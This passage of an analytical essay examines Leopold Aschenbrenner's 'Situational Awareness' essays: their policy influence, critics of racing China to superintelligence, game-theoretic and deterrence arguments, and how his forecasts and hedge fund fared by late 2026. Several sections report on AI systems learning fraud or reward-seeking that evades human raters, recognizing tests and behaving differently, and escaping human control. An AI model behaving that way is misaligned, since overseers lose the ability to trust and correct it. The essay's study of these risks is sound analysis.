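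These impressions from people who knew him are useful, but they are limited evidence of his influence in Washington. Fortune spoke to more than a dozen of Aschenbrenner's friends, former colleagues and acquaintances, as well as investors and Silicon Valley insiders. It did not name an official who said that the essays had changed a decision. Aaronson, who had called Aschenbrenner a friend on his own blog in June 2024, told Fortune about a prediction he had made about generals when he first read the essays. Aschenbrenner declined to comment.

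In the same conversation with Douthat, Vance said he had read a paper by an earlier guest but had not listened to the podcast. The guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, and the paper was *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself and the United States and China race. In *AI #117*, Mowshowitz concluded that people should write essays because someone like the vice president might read them. Vance's remark is firmer evidence than anything in Fortune's profile about officials and Aschenbrenner, though it doesn't prove that the paper changed his policy.

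The best testimony that people acted on Aschenbrenner's views comes from investing. Graham Duncan, an experienced investor, told Fortune that he found the essays "provocative", and he put his own money into Aschenbrenner's fund. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025 and technology shares fell, one large fund reportedly held on to its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine."

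Aschenbrenner's influence on policy was probably modest. He did not start the race framing, and the official documents can be explained without him. He probably helped shift the framing from a general contest over AI to a contest over AGI, and made that idea respectable among people who would not have heard it from friends at an AI lab. Harris and Harris, who had held similar views for four years, credited him with this.

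It is harder to say how much of that was due to the interview. When Harris and Harris discuss Aschenbrenner, they link to his essays and to The Information's report of his dismissal, and Ivanka Trump also recommended the essays. But the essays and the interview came out on the same day, so their effects cannot be separated by date. Some readers surely opened the 165-page document only because they had heard him talk for four and a half hours, but nobody has counted them, and no public record would make that possible.

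### What officials adopted and left out

A comparison of the contents is more revealing than the question of credit.

| Part of his case | Commission's AGI proposal, 2024 | AI Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency and staying ahead of China | Main aim | Main aim |
| Chips, power and data centres | Contracts and top priority for supplies | Faster permits and a larger grid |
| Laboratory security | Absent | Voluntary cooperation with companies |
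| A lead to spend on safety | Absent | Research on control, but no plan to slow down |
| A bargain with China | Absent | Absent; counters China in international bodies |

Officials adopted the proposals for more building and mostly left out those for restraint. Tight security slows researchers down and annoys the companies that employ them. A safety margin is useful only if the leader is willing to give some of it up. An offer to China would need concessions that few American politicians could defend. Urgency and new power stations, by contrast, suited the companies, their investors and the Commission's hawks.

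The omissions change the argument. Unless the leader is prepared to pause, a lead gives no extra safety, and the race has no planned end. Weak security has a similar effect, because a country that lets its rival copy its models pays for the rival's development as well as its own. Harris and Harris wrote that America had "no lead for us to lose" until it secured its laboratories, a blunter version of the point than Aschenbrenner's.

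Their report credits Aschenbrenner more openly than any other policy document does, and it keeps most of what the officials dropped. After interviewing more than a hundred specialists, they proposed secure data centres, strict vetting of staff, serious work on the loss of control, and a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons. They also wanted to move fast and to disrupt rival projects, which he had recommended too.

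Officials may have got the idea of a race from older sources, such as the export controls and the companies' lobbyists, in which case they were not leaving out parts of Aschenbrenner's argument, since they had not started from it. Or they may have read Aschenbrenner and kept only what they liked. Aaronson feared the second possibility. He told Fortune that even if Aschenbrenner did not believe in accelerating at all costs, "his essay will be used by people who do". A former strategist in the effective altruism movement, from which Aschenbrenner came, complained that he was helping to bring about a race to AGI by promoting the idea.

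The administration did not even keep to a strict version of the race framing. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found in 2026 that commercial deals and looser export controls had moved policy away from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. Selling better chips to the other side might make sense in a contest for customers, but hardly if a few months' lead in superintelligence would decide the balance of power.

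## The case against racing, from people who expect superintelligence

Some of Aschenbrenner's sharpest critics agree with him that superintelligence could arrive within years and could overpower any state, which is why they think racing to build it would be a terrible mistake. They disagree with him mainly about alignment, which he regards as a hard engineering problem that a project with a clear lead can solve.

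### His plan for alignment

Aschenbrenner told Patel that people themselves would have to align the early automated researchers, which would then help align their successors during the intelligence explosion.

He expected trouble to begin when developers trained models to pursue long tasks. An agent that learns to make money by trial and error may discover that fraud works, and training then strengthens the habit. Developers can teach rules such as "don't lie" by penalizing any cheating they notice, but not once the agent's work becomes too complex to follow. He called finding a replacement for human feedback a "solvable problem" and said he was optimistic about several methods, though he didn't explain them.

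He also thought the early systems would probably reason in written English, so developers could read their reasoning. He expected this advantage to be temporary, since a more efficient design might later reason in internal states that nobody could read. In less than a year, a laboratory might go from familiar systems to an alien one that could hack the military if something went wrong. Aschenbrenner called this "an incredibly hairy period" and relied on the automated researchers to get through it. A project with a clear lead could give them 90% of its computing power for alignment work.

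He admitted that the evidence might be too ambiguous to show whether the systems were safe. He thought this made a safety margin and a good chain of command more important.

Patel worried that solving alignment would intensify human conflict, because the future would then depend on whose wishes the AIs followed. Aschenbrenner largely agreed. He wanted AI police and soldiers to believe in the Constitution the way a Supreme Court justice does, and each political party to have its own superintelligence.

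### Why critics think the plan would fail

Mowshowitz praised Aschenbrenner's courage in setting all this out, but found the alignment segment "super frustrating". He summarized the plan as "get the AIs to do our alignment homework" and thought alignment might be the worst task to give them, because it is so complex and can fail in so many ways. Developers would also have to judge the results, and if they can't tell whether an agent's code hides a hack, they may not be able to tell whether its alignment research is sound.

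He thought human feedback would fail earlier than Aschenbrenner expected. Aschenbrenner assumed that people reliably spot bad behaviour until the work becomes too complex for them. But a model trained to get human approval may learn to do whatever gets it, including things the raters missed or would have rejected on reflection.

Mowshowitz's other main objection is that people could lose control even if every AI obeys its owner. Once each party or company has a superintelligence, each can gain by supervising it less and letting it make more decisions, and those that refuse fall behind. A lead over China wouldn't prevent this, because the competitors could all be American.

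Aschenbrenner had agreed with Patel that a democratic coalition should keep its alignment methods from China. Mowshowitz also objected to this secrecy, which he thought would end any hope of cooperation and leave Americans exposed to an accident in China that their own research might have prevented.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, responded to Aschenbrenner's essays in June 2024. He agreed that superintelligence was probably 5 or 15 years away rather than more than 50, and that the laboratories needed far better security. But he thought nobody was close to being able to control it. He argued that Aschenbrenner's plan required several unknown breakthroughs within months, in a field that had progressed more slowly than forecasters expected, and that a large government bureaucracy would then have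 to get almost every technical decision right. If superintelligence needed less computing power than Aschenbrenner expected, the United States might do all of this and still not have a long enough lead.

Bensinger wanted the United States to lead an international alliance to prohibit AI smarter than people until the science was much further along. As a first step, governments could restrict advanced development to a few monitored clusters. The same rules would apply to every country that signed, with no exemption for governments. He argued that governments ban things all the time, and that a ban can work even if it is a little too broad. He also saw a contradiction in Aschenbrenner's scenario, because officials who understood superintelligence well enough to build it safely would also understand why they should stop.

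His own plan needs rival governments to agree about the danger and to enforce a ban for a long time while chips and algorithms improve. Whether it is less likely to succeed than Aschenbrenner's plan depends mostly on how hard alignment is, and neither man had evidence that could persuade the other. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 5% would see a ban as a large and risky sacrifice, while someone who puts it at 90% would think almost any ban is worth trying.

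The MIT physicist Max Tegmark made a similar argument in October 2024 in *The Hopium Wars*. He was mainly criticizing Amodei's "entente", but his argument applies equally to Aschenbrenner. Tegmark called the contest over AGI a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one builds a system that nobody can control, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. He expected both sides to lose because developers were closer to building AGI than to controlling it.

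Tegmark's alternative was "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that help with specific goals, such as finding medicines or driving cars. Each country would set safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as it already does for drugs and aircraft. Regulators require a jet engine to have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour, and he wanted AGI developers to give similar numerical guarantees before they could proceed. The United States and China could adopt such rules separately and coordinate them later, without first needing a treaty.

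This works only if both governments share his pessimism. A government that expects to control AGI has little reason to hold back its own companies. It would also be hard to define which systems count as tools, since a system that writes software for customers can write software for AI research too.

### How the case for racing can defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued against racing without claiming to know how hard alignment is. They accepted, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage, and that states understand this and care most about survival. They argued that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous.

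The most immediate danger is war. If an American project threatened to neutralize China's nuclear weapons, Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeded. Katzke and Futerman saw three ways the United States might avoid this. China might not understand the stakes, but then there would be no Chinese project to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but that would be difficult because the data centres would be so large. Or China might hold back because it thought it could still win, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no time to spare for safety. Aschenbrenner wants a long lead that Chinese leaders can clearly see, which is the situation most likely to provoke an attack.

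The risk of theft creates a similar problem. China stays close behind if it can steal the research, but security good enough to stop the theft gives China more reason to use force.

The next danger is loss of control, because a system that can defeat every foreign military could also defeat its owner's. Katzke and Futerman reasoned that one state would gain a decisive advantage only if its systems improved extremely fast, since other states could keep up with gradual progress. Rapid improvement also leaves the least time to develop new safety methods, and a race encourages developers to move people and chips away from that work.

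Finally, the small group in control of superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreigners. That would make a coup much easier, and the institutions the race was meant to protect might not survive it. When Patel raised a version of this objection in the interview, Aschenbrenner answered that American checks and balances had lasted for two centuries, but those checks have never had to restrain anyone with superintelligence.

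Futerman had argued five months earlier, in *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), that the essays made a race more likely by presenting AI as a threat to the nation rather than to humanity. The later paper's argument is stronger because it doesn't depend on how much influence Aschenbrenner had.

Its argument applies best to a deliberate dash for superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman said America could keep a general lead in technology without such a dash. They also assumed that China would see the danger in time and be willing to risk war over it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also opposed racing but were less sure of this assumption. They thought leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and found it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over activity that looked harmless. They thought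 an attack was more likely if it became obvious that a rival's systems were undergoing an intelligence explosion.

### Two kinds of dilemma

Katzke and Futerman thought the AI race was a trust dilemma, in which a state prefers to hold back as long as its rival does too. People often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. The table scores each outcome for one state, with higher numbers being better. The trust dilemma figures come from Katzke and Futerman, and the prisoner's dilemma figures differ in only one outcome.

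| Game | The state's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust dilemma | Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Trust dilemma | Race | 2 | 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | 12 | 1 |

In both games, a state whose rival races does better by racing too, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0. If the rival holds back, the state does better by holding back too in the trust dilemma (10 instead of 2), but by racing in the prisoner's dilemma (12 instead of 10).

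The value of winning alone depends on what one expects to follow. Aschenbrenner's beliefs make it high, since winning may be better than a shared pause if the United States can control its superintelligence, deter an attack and remain a democracy. It is low for anyone who thinks victory would probably bring war, loss of control or dictatorship. Tegmark was more pessimistic still. If every superintelligence escapes control, a state gains nothing by racing, even when its rival is racing.

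Each government acts on its own beliefs, so both have to see the danger. If Beijing thinks alignment is easy, American restraint alone won't persuade it to stop.

A state can have good reason to hold back without fully trusting its rival. Suppose it thinks the rival will hold back with probability p. In the trust dilemma, its expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p, from racing. Holding back is better when p is more than one in nine, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman concluded that inspections could be far from perfect and still be enough.

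That conclusion depends heavily on the zero in the table, which is the payoff for a state that holds back while its rival races. If being conquered is scored at −50 instead, the state needs to be about 86% sure that its rival will hold back too. A government that cares most about survival might well choose a number like that, so Katzke and Futerman probably gave too little weight to inspections.

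They also gave an example of a state that would still race. In it, American officials think that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control of it, and that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider as bad as losing control. They therefore build it. If an agreement reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, they would hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

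### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposed a way to discourage racing that requires much less trust. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

Their scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to gain a monopoly on superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, with cyberattacks or missiles aimed at its data centres. If every government knows this, none has much reason to try. The three said they were describing a situation that might soon exist, not calling for attacks. They contrasted their approach with "aggressive calls to seize strategic monopoly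 through superintelligence."

Aschenbrenner also wanted America to prepare sabotage, but as a way to win the race, whereas MAIM would leave America's own project exposed to the same threat. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a believable threat of sabotage would reduce the payoff of 12 that a state hopes to gain by racing alone. If that payoff fell below 10, the game would become a trust dilemma.

The threat may not be believable, though. Rendall and colleagues were unsure whether cyberattacks could stop a project. Missile strikes on data centres might be more effective, but a strike on a nuclear power could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent.

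It would also be hard to know when to act. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but an intelligence explosion might begin without any visible change at the data centre. A government that attacked too early would be starting a conflict over ordinary commercial computing, but if it waited for proof, it might be too late. Destroying the building would not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere. MAIM is also harder to achieve than nuclear deterrence because it has to stop states from developing a technology, rather than from using weapons they already have.

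MAIM is more convincing as a reason for caution than as a stable system. Katzke and Futerman agree with its defenders that a visible rush to superintelligence would invite attack. The two sides disagree about whether both governments would realize this early enough to avoid rushing.

### Whether an agreement could be checked

Aschenbrenner's main objection to proposals for restraint was that a treaty would collapse because cheating would be too tempting. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have identified a more general obstacle. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating without seeing so much that they learn military secrets, and many arms agreements fail because no level of access satisfies both sides.

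Katzke and Futerman accepted that this makes a treaty on AI in general unlikely, since armies and businesses use similar systems. They were more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, because a project to build it would need the very largest data centres and no economy would yet depend on it. Satellites could track the construction, and auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring devices on the chips could provide further checks. States could keep military AI in other buildings to protect their secrets.

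The separation is less clear on Aschenbrenner's path to superintelligence, where the automated researchers are much the same models that companies sell as remote workers and can run on the same chips. Inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing, which raises much of the problem that Coe and Vaynman described. Katzke and Futerman conceded that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make checking harder.

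Rendall and colleagues went further. They expected that better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so an agreement to restrict it would buy time but could not last forever. They were more confident about joint safety research, which might succeed even if other agreements failed and would help whichever country built superintelligence first. This research would require America to share the alignment methods that Aschenbrenner wanted to keep secret.

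### Whether leaders spend their lead on safety

A lead can also provide time, and Aschenbrenner wrote that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues replied that this assumes the American government would want to do so. The Trump administration had announced that it sought global dominance in AI but had shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

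The months gained would be worth more if automated researchers could do useful alignment work, which was largely speculation when Aschenbrenner described it to Patel. Rendall and colleagues noted that AI coding agents had become crucial to AI engineering by 2026, so part of what he described has happened. But engineers can test whether code runs, whereas the dangerous part of his plan comes later, when people can no longer check the work. Rendall and colleagues also pointed out that leading systems can often recognize a test and sometimes change their behaviour in response. A laboratory that paused for a few months might therefore be unable to trust its own safety tests.

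Developers also might not take the time. In February 2026 Anthropic, whose chief executive had warned that people could lose control of AI, dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It could still pause, especially if its competitors agreed to do the same.

Aschenbrenner had predicted this kind of behaviour. He told Patel that commercial laboratories racing one another could not hold back for three months, which was one of his reasons for expecting a government project to do better. Anthropic's closest competitors include other American companies, so even a two-year national lead over China would not have made it safe for Anthropic to pause alone. A national lead would give developers more time only if someone were able and willing to make all the American ones slow down together. The 2025 AI Action Plan contained no plan for that.

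## How the forecasts have fared to the end of 2026

By December 2026, several of the dates Aschenbrenner gave Patel had arrived. Six of his statements are specific enough to score. He hedged most of them, so whether he got the rough size of the change right matters more than an error of a few months.

### Clusters, spending and revenue

Aschenbrenner expected a 1 GW training cluster by 2026, costing tens of billions of dollars. In November 2025 the research group Epoch AI, which estimates the size of data centres from satellite images and permits, projected that five American sites would reach 1 GW during 2026. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had put the price of a gigawatt of data-centre capacity at $50 billion to $60 billion. The forecast was therefore probably right, though Epoch's figures are projections. They also cover whole sites, which companies use to serve customers as well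 as to train models, while Aschenbrenner was talking only about training.

He also told Patel that the industry was on track for $1 trillion of total AI investment by 2027, which in his essay on clusters meant $1 trillion a year. The essay had estimated about $500 billion for 2026. A newsletter's profile of Aschenbrenner cited a Bloomberg estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend about $650 billion on capital investment that year, close to the figure from Phillips-Robins and colleagues. The $650 billion includes some non-AI spending but leaves out smaller companies and most of the world outside America. Spending would have to grow by about 54% from that level to reach $1 trillion in 2027.

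Chip sales have also grown faster than a forecast Aschenbrenner cited from Nvidia's rival AMD, which expected the entire market for AI accelerators to reach $400 billion by 2027. When he spoke, Nvidia was selling about $25 billion of data-centre products a quarter. In the quarter it reported in November 2026, it sold about $108 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). That is a rate of more than $430 billion a year.

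Aschenbrenner supposed that AI revenue might reach $10 billion a year by the end of 2024 and then double every six months, which gives $80 billion by mid-2026 and $160 billion by the end of that year. He told Patel that $100 billion might come "maybe by 2026". Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion in early 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026, according to figures in Aschenbrenner's latest investor letter, which the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷* (2026). Anthropic's prospectus is a more reliable source, and it makes the October figure believable. It lists third-quarter revenue of about $16.96 billion, or $68 billion a year, up 47% on the previous quarter, as Huang (2026) reported in *季虧65%仍喊多 AI股神信件點名輸家*.

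Ifeng calculated that OpenAI and Anthropic would need to grow roughly sevenfold to reach $1 trillion in combined annual revenue, which implies a current total of about $140 billion. The industry therefore passed $100 billion about when Aschenbrenner expected, though Anthropic alone was still just short of that in October.

Growth is now closer to his assumption. Anthropic's revenue doubled about every three and a half months on average between early 2025 and October 2026, but at the current rate of 47% a quarter it doubles every five and a half months. The company has also committed about $900 billion to computing and infrastructure, thirteen times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Those bills presumably fall due over many years, but Anthropic can pay them only if it keeps growing quickly.

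### From graduates to remote workers

Aschenbrenner told Patel that by 2025 or 2026 models would be "basically smarter than most college graduates". In his essays he wrote, more cautiously, "many college graduates" (quoted in The Free Press). Neither version defines "smarter", but the evidence favours him on tasks with a clear right answer. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimization. Those people were better at such tasks than the average graduate.

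Models do less well at whole pieces of professional work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. The models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

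The tasks came from one employer, so the sample is small, and many graduates would fail the same test. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor when they analysed a data centre. But a worker who cannot tell that a colleague's version is better needs close supervision, and Aschenbrenner predicted a "drop-in remote worker" that could work for weeks without it.

Models learned to reason at length sooner than Aschenbrenner expected. He thought this would take developers between six months and three years. OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, in September 2024, three months after the interview. The model could already reason coherently for thousands of tokens, the test he had proposed for a year after the interview.

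His larger hope was for models that could work on one problem for months. METR measures progress towards this with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026, and METR found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Aschenbrenner's example of three million tokens represented 500 hours of human thought. At that rate, going from 27 hours to 500 would take just over four more doublings, or about 15 months, so a model would reach 500 hours in early 2028, after his three-year period ends in June 2027. The comparison is rough, and a 50% success rate is a lower standard than an employee would have to meet.

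### Faster research

Aschenbrenner expected the first automated research engineer in 2026 or 2027, and thought it would double the speed of AI research. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research.

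*爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (Xiaojing, 2026), a Tencent article on Aschenbrenner's letter, gives more precise figures, putting METR's estimate at 1.9 times and AI's share of the speed-up at about 80%. On those numbers, AI assistance alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is less than the doubling Aschenbrenner described to Patel but within the range of 1.5 to 2 in his essays, and his forecast still has a year left. METR's estimate covers only one company and one kind of task, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

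The letter's figures show how much extra work this progress took. According to Xiaojing, Anthropic's agents now work 19 hours for every hour a human researcher works, and each engineer delivers more than 45 times as much code as in 2024. The company's own use of Claude took up about 15% of its computing power in September 2026. OpenAI gets about eight agent workdays for each human one, up from 0.7 in May 2025. A 45-fold increase in code alongside a 1.9-fold increase in progress fits Patel's objection that research does not grow in proportion to input. Aschenbrenner also allowed for very steeply diminishing returns, since he expected several hundred thousand times as many researchers to speed up progress only tenfold.

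The gains are also uneven. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the two- to four-hour research tasks that staff gave them, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. People still have to do or repair most of the longer tasks.

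| Forecast in June 2024 | Position by December 2026 | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1 GW cluster by 2026 | Five American sites due to reach 1 GW during the year | Epoch AI (2025) | Probably met |
| $1 trillion of AI investment by 2027 | About $650 billion in 2026 from the largest cloud companies | Profile of Aschenbrenner | Undecided, on course |
| Revenue near $100 billion, "maybe by 2026" | About $140 billion a year for OpenAI and Anthropic together | Ifeng | Met |
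| Models smarter than most graduates by 2025–26 | Level with skilled people on checkable tasks, below Epoch AI's staff on whole projects | METR, Epoch AI | Met on checkable tasks |
| Long reasoning within six months to three years | Thousands of tokens after three months, but not yet months of work | METR | Early at first, the rest undecided |
| An automated engineer that doubles research speed by 2026–27 | About 1.9 times at Anthropic, most of it from AI | METR, Xiaojing | Undecided, close |

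Aschenbrenner's forecast of AGI is also unresolved. He defined AGI as AI that can fully do an AI researcher's job. Models can do much of that work, but they cannot yet fully do the job.

### What the sceptics got right

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder was among the first to respond to *Situational Awareness*. In a June 2024 video, she argued that shortages of energy and data would stop the trend.

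So far companies have found the power they need. Aschenbrenner predicted that electricity would hold back American construction more than chips would, and that gas from the Marcellus shale would supply data centres despite the technology companies' climate pledges. Dubach checked the dated forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essays against events up to 21 May 2026 and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. The objection that there won't be enough power could still prove right for the much larger clusters Aschenbrenner expected by 2028 and 2030.

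The data objection has fared worse. METR's time horizons were still lengthening quickly two years after the date when Aschenbrenner expected existing text to run short, because developers had found that they could use reinforcement learning to improve models without a matching supply of new text. This method works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's results suggest that models are weaker where someone has to judge the quality of the work, though METR found that they were also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

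Other sceptics thought the date was decades too early. In Lawfare, Kannegieter cited a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds of automating complex knowledge work, such as their own, by 2060, and all labour only in the 2100s. Agents already complete nearly half of OpenAI's shorter research tasks unaided, so 2060 looks much too late. But Kannegieter's policy argument doesn't depend on that date. Even a ten-year delay would allow time for work on safety and diplomacy, and would remove the reason for desperate measures to win a race by 2027.

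Patel's warning about hidden gaps has held up best, and Epoch AI has listed several of them. Aschenbrenner had allowed for such gaps taking a year or two to close, so the disagreement is about how long the remaining gaps will last.

According to John Cassidy's *What Does the Humbling of Leopold Aschenbrenner Mean for the A.I. Bubble?* (The New Yorker, 2026), the optimism also depends on American companies dominating the industry and on customers paying high prices for their best models. Anthropic's sales show that many customers pay these prices, but stronger competition could force prices down even if the models keep improving.

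### The rise and fall of the fund

Aschenbrenner's investment firm, also called Situational Awareness, was another test of his judgment. Patel had asked him about investors who were right about the internet but lost their money by buying or selling at the wrong time. Aschenbrenner answered that "not blowing up is task number one and two", and that he would have to be very careful about the firm's overall risk.

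Aschenbrenner's fund started in November 2024 with just over $100 million, according to *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026). It had passed $4 billion by the start of 2026 and grew roughly tenfold by June. He bought shares in companies that supply memory chips, data centres and power, and bet against software companies whose products he expected AI to replace.

| Period | Return |
|---|---|
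| Second quarter of 2025 | +67% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | +33% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | +56% |
| First half of 2026 | +439% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | −65% |

*On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) reports the gains, and *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports the loss given in the investor letter.

In July 2026 the fund held about $45 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that it had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own. That month traders began to doubt that spending on AI would pay off, and some memory-chip shares fell by 30%. Rival traders worked out what Aschenbrenner owned and bet against it, expecting him to have to sell. Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan demanded collateral he could not produce, and on 30 July he sold all his publicly traded shares to the hedge fund Citadel in a single trade,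 according to AI World's *The big AI short that broke Situational Awareness* (2026).

Son (2026) estimated in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* that about $10 billion remained, a fall of $35 billion. Varun ranked this as the largest trading loss in history. According to the letter, the July loss was 67%, which would have left closer to $15 billion, so the early estimates of what remained may have been too low.

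The fund survived because it still owned stakes in private companies, above all Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* that it was investing again within a week, with a $400 million bet. At the end of September it was still up 88.5% for the year, because it had grown to 5.39 times its starting value by the end of June before losing 65%. Only people who had invested by New Year received that return, and anyone who joined at the end of June had lost 65%.

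Ifeng reported that the Anthropic stake, which the fund bought in early 2025, had gained about 14.8 times its value by the time of the letter. Anthropic sold shares to the public on 18 November at $83 each and raised about $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering ever. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day.

### Why the returns are weak evidence about AGI

The fund's gains support Aschenbrenner's forecast of the data-centre build-out much more than his forecast of what it will produce. Memory-chip makers profit when companies build data centres, whether or not their models ever do a researcher's job. Even if the spending is a bubble, an investor can make a fortune before it bursts.

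The fund also made bets within the AI industry that had little to do with AGI. Its filing for the first quarter of 2026 listed put options, which gain value when a share price falls, on $8.46 billion of shares in almost every major AI chip company (*Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F*, 2026). The return on such trades depends on what other investors believe at the time.

Borrowing made the timing matter even more. A fund with no debt could have waited for share prices to recover after a fall. But a fund that borrows three dollars for every dollar of its own holds four dollars of shares, so a 25% fall wipes it out, even if the shares later recover.

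The Free Press compared his strategy to "going full Kelly", Wall Street slang for seeking the highest possible return with no regard for risk. The actual Kelly formula does take account of risk, but only as well as the investor can estimate it:

L = m / s²

L is the value of shares to hold for each dollar of the fund's own money, m is the yearly return the investor expects above the cost of borrowing, and s is the volatility of the shares. At a volatility of 40%, an investor who expects an extra 64% a year should hold four dollars of shares for each dollar of the fund's own money (0.64 / 0.4² = 4). If the true extra return is 16%, the investor should hold only one dollar of shares, and holding four will lose nearly half the fund in a typical year. Whether or not Aschenbrenner used the formula, an investor who is right about the direction of a forecast can still be ruined by believing in it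 too strongly.

Stanciuc concluded that the fund failed because of poor risk management and that its thesis might still be correct. This is fair, since the July crash didn't show that models had stopped improving. But if heavy borrowing explains the loss, it also explains much of the gain, and neither is much evidence of when AGI will come. METR's measurements are better evidence because they don't depend on share prices.

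### The letter of November 2026

On 24 November Aschenbrenner sent his investors a 167-page letter. The Wall Street Journal reported on it the next day, and a copy spread online over the weekend. Many of the details below come from accounts of that copy. Huang cautioned that nobody had confirmed it was the original.

Aschenbrenner told investors that he had stopped borrowing, suspended bets against companies, and was hiring an experienced chief risk officer. Dina quoted his new rule as "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never." He expects to bet against shares again and may resume borrowing at lower levels.

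His forecasts have become bolder. In the letter, he predicts "full-on superintelligence" in 2028 and about three ordinary years' worth of AI progress in 2027, with a range of two to six. According to Ifeng, he predicts that Claude will fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by that November. Huang instead reports that he gives full automation a 50% chance by June 2027. He concedes in the letter that he assumed the curve behind the forecast and did not fit it to data.

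He also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $1 trillion of annualized revenue by the end of 2027. They could get there if, for example, 50,000 companies each spent about $20 million on Claude. Professional investors expected $120 billion to $200 billion for Anthropic by then. Meanwhile, more than 400 of the companies in the S&P 500 might lose most of their value.

The Economist's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky—and important* (2026) presents the letter as an example of the split between Silicon Valley and Wall Street. Elon Musk mocked the fund's losses. He then agreed with Aschenbrenner about superintelligence and robots, but warned that timing matters a great deal when prices swing so sharply.

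Stephen Witt profiled him that month for The New Yorker in *After a Record Loss, Leopold Aschenbrenner Is Still Betting Everything on A.I.* (2026). Aschenbrenner told him that 2027 would be the last year in which modern life "still feels a little normal". He also admitted to an "arrogant West Coast attitude" towards New York investors and said that "the market humbled us". Varun quoted both of these remarks.

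Witt credited Aschenbrenner with correctly predicting that AI spending would rival the American defence budget, that traditional software companies would struggle, and that AI would outperform people with doctorates. The list is fair, but it omits his forecasts about government, which Dubach found weaker.

### What he stands to gain

In 2024 Aschenbrenner told Patel that his investment firm would give him independence. He said that most people who understood AI worked at the laboratories and could not speak freely, but he could be a public "voice of reason" and advise important people. Fortune (2025) reported that by October 2025 he was holding private discussions with technology executives and policymakers while running a fund of about $1.5 billion.

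Aschenbrenner is now less independent than he had planned to be. Anthropic is his fund's largest private investment, and the letter said it would be the largest holding even if he were starting from scratch. He has since married Avital Balwit of Anthropic. According to Varun, he also shares an office with Patel, so the podcast is not a neutral place to test his views.

His investments don't make his forecasts false, but they are a reason to give his prediction of Anthropic's revenue less weight than the company's prospectus or an estimate by METR. His policy advice calls for the same caution, because faster permits for power plants would help companies he has invested in and a long pause in AI development would hurt his largest holding.

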